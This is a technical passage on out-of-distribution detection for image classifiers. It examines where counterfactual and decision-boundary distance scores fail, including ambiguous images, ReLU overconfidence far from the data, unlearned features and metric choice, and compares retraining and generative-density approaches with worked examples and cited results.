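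A generated counterfactual needs to be checked independently of the detector it was meant to satisfy, as the results of Liznerski and colleagues show. The table covers two of their detectors, both trained with example anomalies. The first column of figures gives the AUROC for telling normal images from counterfactuals using the detector's own score, where 50% is ideal. The second gives the counterfactuals' distance from normal images, measured in the features of a standard image network, as a percentage of the real anomalies' distance. The last two give the detector's AUROC for real anomalies after training on real normal images and after training on counterfactuals instead.

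| Images and detector | Normal against counterfactual | Relative distance | Trained on real images | Trained on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, binary classifier | 55.6 | 56 | 97.1 | 80.6 |
| Coloured digits, hypersphere classifier | 55.8 | 95 | 95.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, binary classifier | 47.5 | 116 | 96.0 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10, hypersphere classifier | 49.9 | 300 | 95.9 | 54.8 |

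Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals are mostly realistic and can serve as normal training data. This is a fair reading for coloured digits but too generous for CIFAR-10. There, the hypersphere classifier can't distinguish the counterfactuals from normal images, yet by the independent measure they are three times as far from normal images as the anomalies they were supposed to correct. A detector trained on them does little better than guessing.

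Some methods try to prevent the problem during the search. Amico and colleagues suggest requiring an LOF of at most 1.25 when the alarm threshold is 1.5, which moves the counterfactual into a denser part of the data but requires a larger change. Guyomard et al. (2026), in *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations*, aim for counterfactuals that fit the distribution of the target class, not just that of the whole dataset. Neither a density score nor a trust score guarantees that a picture will look normal to a person, so Delaney and colleagues call for user tests to find out what people regard as OOD and which measure best matches their judgement.

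## Where distance and atypicality come apart

A detector based on boundary distance can flag an ordinary image that lies between two classes and accept a strange one that the network places deep inside a class region. A person sees an explanation only when the detector flags an input, so they would not see one for the strange image. The distance also depends on which features the network has learned and on the choice of metric.

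### Familiar images near a boundary

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 classes. A picture of a desk may contain both a keyboard and a mouse, and a good network should give both classes high logits. The embedding then lies close to the boundary between them, even though the picture is typical of the dataset.

Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out ambiguous ID images from ImageNet and computed several scores from the logits of five networks, including the softmax probability. On average, the networks' predictions were clearly less confident for these images than for other ImageNet images. ImageNet-OOD supplied the OOD images. It is a near-OOD set of photographs from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of the 1,000 ID classes. The scores separated the ambiguous images from the OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

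That experiment did not include boundary distance. Averaging the distance over many classes doesn't remove the problem. In a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes, an embedding at a class centre has an fDBD score of 0.71, and an embedding halfway between two centres has a score of 0.50. The halfway embedding lies on only one of the 999 boundaries, but it is also half as far from the other 998, while its distance from the training mean is only about 30% smaller. An OOD image with the same embedding gets the same score.

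Such an alarm could still be useful for catching errors, which tend to lie near boundaries, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found for handwritten digits. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should discard incorrect predictions, and that recognising OOD inputs is a poor substitute for this goal. But an alarm doesn't help with the picture of the desk, because both "keyboard" and "mouse" are correct. If the goal is to catch errors, there is also reason to prefer a simpler score. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested how well different scores identify misclassified ID images, simple scores based on the softmax probabilities did best on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

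Another reply is to separate ambiguity from ignorance by training several networks. If they all divide their confidence between "keyboard" and "mouse", the image is ambiguous, but if each is confident of a different class, the training data did not determine the answer. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even for OOD inputs. They tested a related method that uses a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one. On a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the method's OOD detection got worse with more training data and approached that of a single network.

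### Unfamiliar inputs far from every boundary

The opposite error arises because most image networks use ReLUs, units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network becomes almost certain of its answer if the input moves far enough in nearly any direction.

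The proof starts from the fact that the network is linear as long as the same units stay switched on. This divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, with one linear function in each. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back to it, so after a finite number of crossings it must stay in one region for good. There, each logit has the form $\ell_c(\alpha x) = \alpha \, v_c \cdot x + a_c$, and the margin of the predicted class $f$ over class $c$ is

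$$\ell_f(\alpha x) - \ell_c(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_f - v_c) \cdot x + (a_f - a_c).$$

Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, this margin grows without limit and the softmax probability of class $f$ tends to 100%. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only delays this.

The distance to the boundary also grows. A network with finitely many linear pieces has a steepest piece, so no margin can change faster than some fixed rate $L$. By the margin inequality, the distance from the input to any boundary is at least its smallest margin divided by $L$.

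A network with one input $t$ and two classes, A and B, shows the effect. Let the margin of A over B be

$$m(t) = 2 - 2\max(0, t - 2) + 2.5\max(0, t - 4),$$

and let the training data consist of an A at $t = 1$ and a B at $t = 4$. The boundaries are at 3 and 8, and the training mean is 2.5.

| Input | Predicted class | Margin | Boundary distance | Distance divided by distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
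| $t = 1$ | A | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| $t = 4$ | B | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $t = 100$ | A | 46 | 92 | 0.94 |

The input at 100 is far from all the training data, but it has by far the largest boundary distance. Dividing by the distance from the mean removes the growth, as it did for the remote embedding in the three-class network, but this input still scores higher than the training example at 4.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can move only a limited distance along a ray. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the distance needed for high confidence by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, both networks were still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. The effect therefore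 also occurs for images with valid pixel values, although these noise images don't look like typical photographs.

Ordinary images can also lie deep inside a class region. Li and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was as confident about striped patterns from the Textures collection as about ID images. They describe such OOD classes as far from the decision boundary, and every score they computed from the logits performed close to chance on the striped images, plausibly because ImageNet contains zebras and tigers, so stripes alone may be strong evidence for a known class. Checking the score's stability doesn't necessarily help, because ROSS's gate rewards any image with a high and steady score.

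Retraining can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the image that the network classified most confidently, and trained the network to give every class the same probability on that image. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC rose from 3.5% to 99.9% for noise altered to raise confidence, and from 85.0% to 98.1% for house numbers. Accuracy did not fall. But training on noise did not help with near-OOD images, as the AUROC for CIFAR-100 stayed at about 85%. Scaling noise up far enough, by a median factor of 45, still raised the network's confidence to 99.9%.

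A different architecture can rule out high confidence far from the data, but the nearest decision boundary can still be far away. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps around the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes at remote inputs. Suppose such a network has one bump at $-1$ for class A and an equally high one at $1$ for class B. At $t = 100$, both logits are nearly zero and both probabilities are about 50%, but the nearest boundary is at 0, 100 units away. Dividing this distance by the input's distance from the training mean, also at 0, gives a score of 1, the same as for the two training examples.

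In embedding space, by contrast, nearly equal logits mean a short distance, because fDBD calculates distance by dividing the difference between two logits by a fixed number. Training that makes the logits of unfamiliar inputs more equal should therefore help fDBD more reliably than it helps a search in pixel space.

### Differences the network never learned

A network can also fail to represent the features that make an input new. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. They then tested it on dogs, whose embeddings almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from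 dogs, so training didn't push it to learn them.

Counterfactual distance should do no better here. If a dog has the same embedding as a cat, it is as far from the aeroplanes and trucks as the cat is. The detector therefore has no basis for flagging the dog for review, even though a person would recognise it immediately.

To estimate how much error no detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each ImageNet network and each OOD set. Each oracle was a linear classifier fitted to the network's embeddings of images labeled as ID or OOD, and they measured its AUROC on new embeddings. An ordinary detector never has these labels, so they treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with the DINOv2 method.

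The reasoning behind this limit applies to every version of counterfactual distance in embedding space. Liu and Qin's formula, the exact quadratic program and the neighbour searches of Stoica and colleagues all compute the score from the embedding $z$ and from information that is the same for every input, such as the final layer's weights or the stored training embeddings. Two inputs with the same $z$ therefore get the same score. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the probability densities of ID and OOD embeddings, no score computed from $z$ can have a higher AUROC than the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(z)/p_{\text{out}}(z)$, however accurate the search is.

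A linear oracle only approximates the best possible score and can underestimate it. If OOD embeddings gather around the training mean in the three-class plane, with the classes on all sides, no straight line separates the two groups, but the distance to the nearest boundary does. Li and colleagues accordingly call the oracle a proxy for the best possible score. A linear classifier is much more flexible in hundreds of dimensions than in two, so its error is probably a fair guide to the irreducible error, though some of it may be reducible.

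The limit also doesn't apply to distances in pixel space, since two images with the same embedding can need different pixel changes to reach a boundary. Pixel distances could therefore give a better score, but the pixel version that Stoica and colleagues tried did worse than their embedding version.

Training may remove the information needed to detect a change of domain. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, training on images from a single domain compresses the embeddings into the few directions that separate the known classes and suppresses directions that would reveal such a change. The paper gives a theoretical argument that both distance-based and logit-based scores then become insensitive to changes of domain. It proposes training the network to reproduce some of the suppressed structure from a DINOv2 model trained on many domains. This addresses the cause directly, but it requires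 retraining the classifier, which detectors like fDBD are designed to avoid.

Larger networks and more varied training data also help, but slowly. At the usual threshold, the softmax probability accepted 77.4% of the ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the large DINOv2 network. Among the 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, AUROC generally rose with accuracy. The most striking gains came from networks first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from that collection, so its classes were not new to those networks. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee better detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that Krumpl and colleagues found slightly worse detection in networks whose higher accuracy came from strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

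### Distances depend on units and layers

The units of measurement can change how inputs rank by counterfactual distance, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a monitor labels a machine "normal" if its temperature is below 80 °C and its pressure is below 10 bar. One machine is at 76 °C and 1 bar, and another is at 50 °C and 4 bar. The table gives the smallest change that would alter each machine's label, first with pressure in bar and then in megapascals (1 bar is 0.1 MPa).

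| Machine | Distance with pressure in bar | Distance with pressure in MPa |
|---|---|---|
| 76 °C, 1 bar | 4 | 0.9 |
| 50 °C, 4 bar | 6 | 0.6 |

With pressure measured in bar, the first machine is closer to the boundary and therefore looks less familiar, but switching to megapascals makes the second machine look less familiar, even though the machines and the monitor are the same. Dividing each variable by its spread in the training data makes the result independent of the units, but this is also a choice of metric, and the earlier law student example showed how much that choice can change a counterfactual.

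Embeddings have no natural units. In the three-class network, multiplying the second coordinate of every embedding by 10 and dividing the matching weights by 10 leaves all the logits unchanged, so the network's predictions and confidence stay the same. But the fDBD score of the embedding $A = (4, 0)$ rises from 0.866 to 0.998, while that of an embedding in the corresponding position in class 2 falls from 0.866 to 0.557. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages such uneven scaling, but the classifier's predictions don't determine the right scale.

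The choice of metric matters on real networks too. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis detector's distance with plain Euclidean distance on a ResNet-50, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, although the new metric described the ID embeddings less accurately. In another experiment, keeping only the directions that worked best for a given OOD set raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the best directions requires knowing which OOD inputs will come. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made a vision transformer worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

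One can still choose better directions from the training data alone. Before computing the scores, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discarded the directions in which training embeddings vary least. This improved most detectors on convolutional networks. On vision transformers, the main directions of the predicted class worked better than those of the whole training set.

The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. Pixel-space distance counts every visible difference, including lighting and background, yet a small, well-chosen pixel change can still move the embedding a long way. The last layer discards much irrelevant variation, but it may also discard the differences between a cat and a dog. Readers can therefore learn little from a counterfactual distance unless they know the layer and the metric.

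### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that all such failures have a common cause. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known label to give, and scores based on embeddings measure whether the input produces unusual features. Li and colleagues call OOD detection with ordinary classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise" and expect no simple fix.

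The criticism applies well to counterfactual distance. This distance measures how much an input has to change before the classifier assigns it to a different class, and many things besides unfamiliarity affect that. The distance may be short because the input belongs to a new class, is a photograph of two known objects, or has been altered by a minimal adversarial attack. A stronger attack can produce a long distance.

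A score that measures distance rather than atypicality can still be useful if the two usually agree. fDBD, for example, did far better than chance on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used neural collapse to predict shortlists of detectors, and their results suggest that a score's success is partly predictable. For a new type of convolutional network, the average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a user has to pick from the shortlist without knowing which detector is best.

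Li and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest as a warning against treating a good benchmark result as a guarantee. Such a result shows that the score worked for the OOD sets and network tested, but a deployed system may receive other kinds of inputs.

Some of their evidence also depends on what one wants from a detector. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, a detector based on the model's softmax probability accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, the same as random flagging would. But those pairs come from image captions and have the same three possible labels, so accepting them is right if the model judges them correctly. Li and colleagues themselves warn that detecting a harmless shift can be less useful than coping with it.

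### Combining scores and retraining the classifier

Combining two scores could catch more out-of-distribution inputs if the scores fail on different ones. Boundary distance and the Mahalanobis score, for example, can disagree about remote embeddings. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to the softmax probability. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another combination, was also inconsistent. Such combinations can't recover a difference that the embedding doesn't contain, so they would not help with the dogs.

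Another approach is to include OOD examples in training. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of other photographs. This improved detection of most OOD sets, though not of handwritten digits, which look quite different from the photographs. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes that came from other sources or had added corruptions. They also added an "unknown" class to a network that separated keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network then classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

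Singla, Murali and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation*, made an early attempt to use counterfactuals for this purpose. Their method repairs an overconfident classifier in three steps:

1. A generator learns to alter an image until the classifier gives a requested output, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these altered images from real ones, which forces the generator to produce realistic results.
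2. The classifier trains for a few more rounds on a mixture of 70% real images and 30% altered ones, with the requested outputs as labels.
3. In use, the discriminator rejects far-OOD images. For the rest, an even spread of the classifier's probabilities is the sign of an ambiguous or near-OOD image.

For a skin lesion classifier, the AUROC on far-OOD photographs of faces rose from 66% to 97%, and FPR95 fell from 90% to 33%. This improvement came from the discriminator, not from the retrained classifier. On unknown lesion types, however, AUROC rose only from 67% to 72%, and the detector still accepted 89% of them as in-distribution at the usual threshold. Accuracy on known lesions fell from 85.9% to 81.2%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached an AUROC of 88% on the unknown lesions, with slightly better accuracy than a single network.

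The evidence on ambiguous images is mixed. On skin lesions, the share of ambiguous images that the detector caught at the usual threshold rose from 21% to 72%, but on handwritten digits, the AUROC for ambiguous images fell from 96% to 86%. The evidence is also partly circular, because Singla and colleagues had no human labels for ambiguity and used another network's uncertainty to decide which images counted as ambiguous.

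This kind of retraining may barely improve a distance-based score. The altered images are labeled with the original classifier's outputs, so an image labeled "50% cat, 50% dog" lies on the original boundary. Training on such images makes confidence fall more gradually near the boundary, but should move the boundary itself very little.

### Generative models

A seemingly more direct method is to use a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training data, and flag any input to which it gives a low probability density. Li and colleagues object that a low density under the ID distribution is not the same as a high probability of coming from another distribution.

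A one-variable example shows the difference. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same distribution with its mean shifted to 2. A perfect model of the ID data gives the highest density to values near 0, and using that density as the score yields an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero fits the ID data very poorly, but it ranks lower values as more familiar and so raises the AUROC to 92.1%, the best possible for these two distributions.

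Experiments with image models gave similar results. Li and colleagues trained a series of generative models on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. The models that described new faces better were not consistently better at detecting the OOD images, and beyond a certain point they became worse. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, was trained on ImageNet and detected iNaturalist images reasonably well, but it failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct a noisy texture accurately although it had never trained on one.

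Choosing the right level of detail is also difficult. Suppose half the training images show dogs from 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats from ten breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will treat a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are equally familiar if the aim is to detect other animals.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) agrees that density alone fails in deep learning, but defends the likelihood ratio as a principled alternative. This ratio divides the density under the ID model by the density under a model of OOD data. In the one-variable example, it falls steadily as the value rises, so it achieves the optimal 92.1% without misrepresenting the ID data.

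However, the ratio requires an assumption about the OOD data. If the OOD values centre on $-2$ instead of 2, the ratio has an AUROC of only 7.9%, while the plain ID density still reaches 85.5%. Density is not the best score in either case, but it is much safer when nobody knows which side the OOD inputs will come from.
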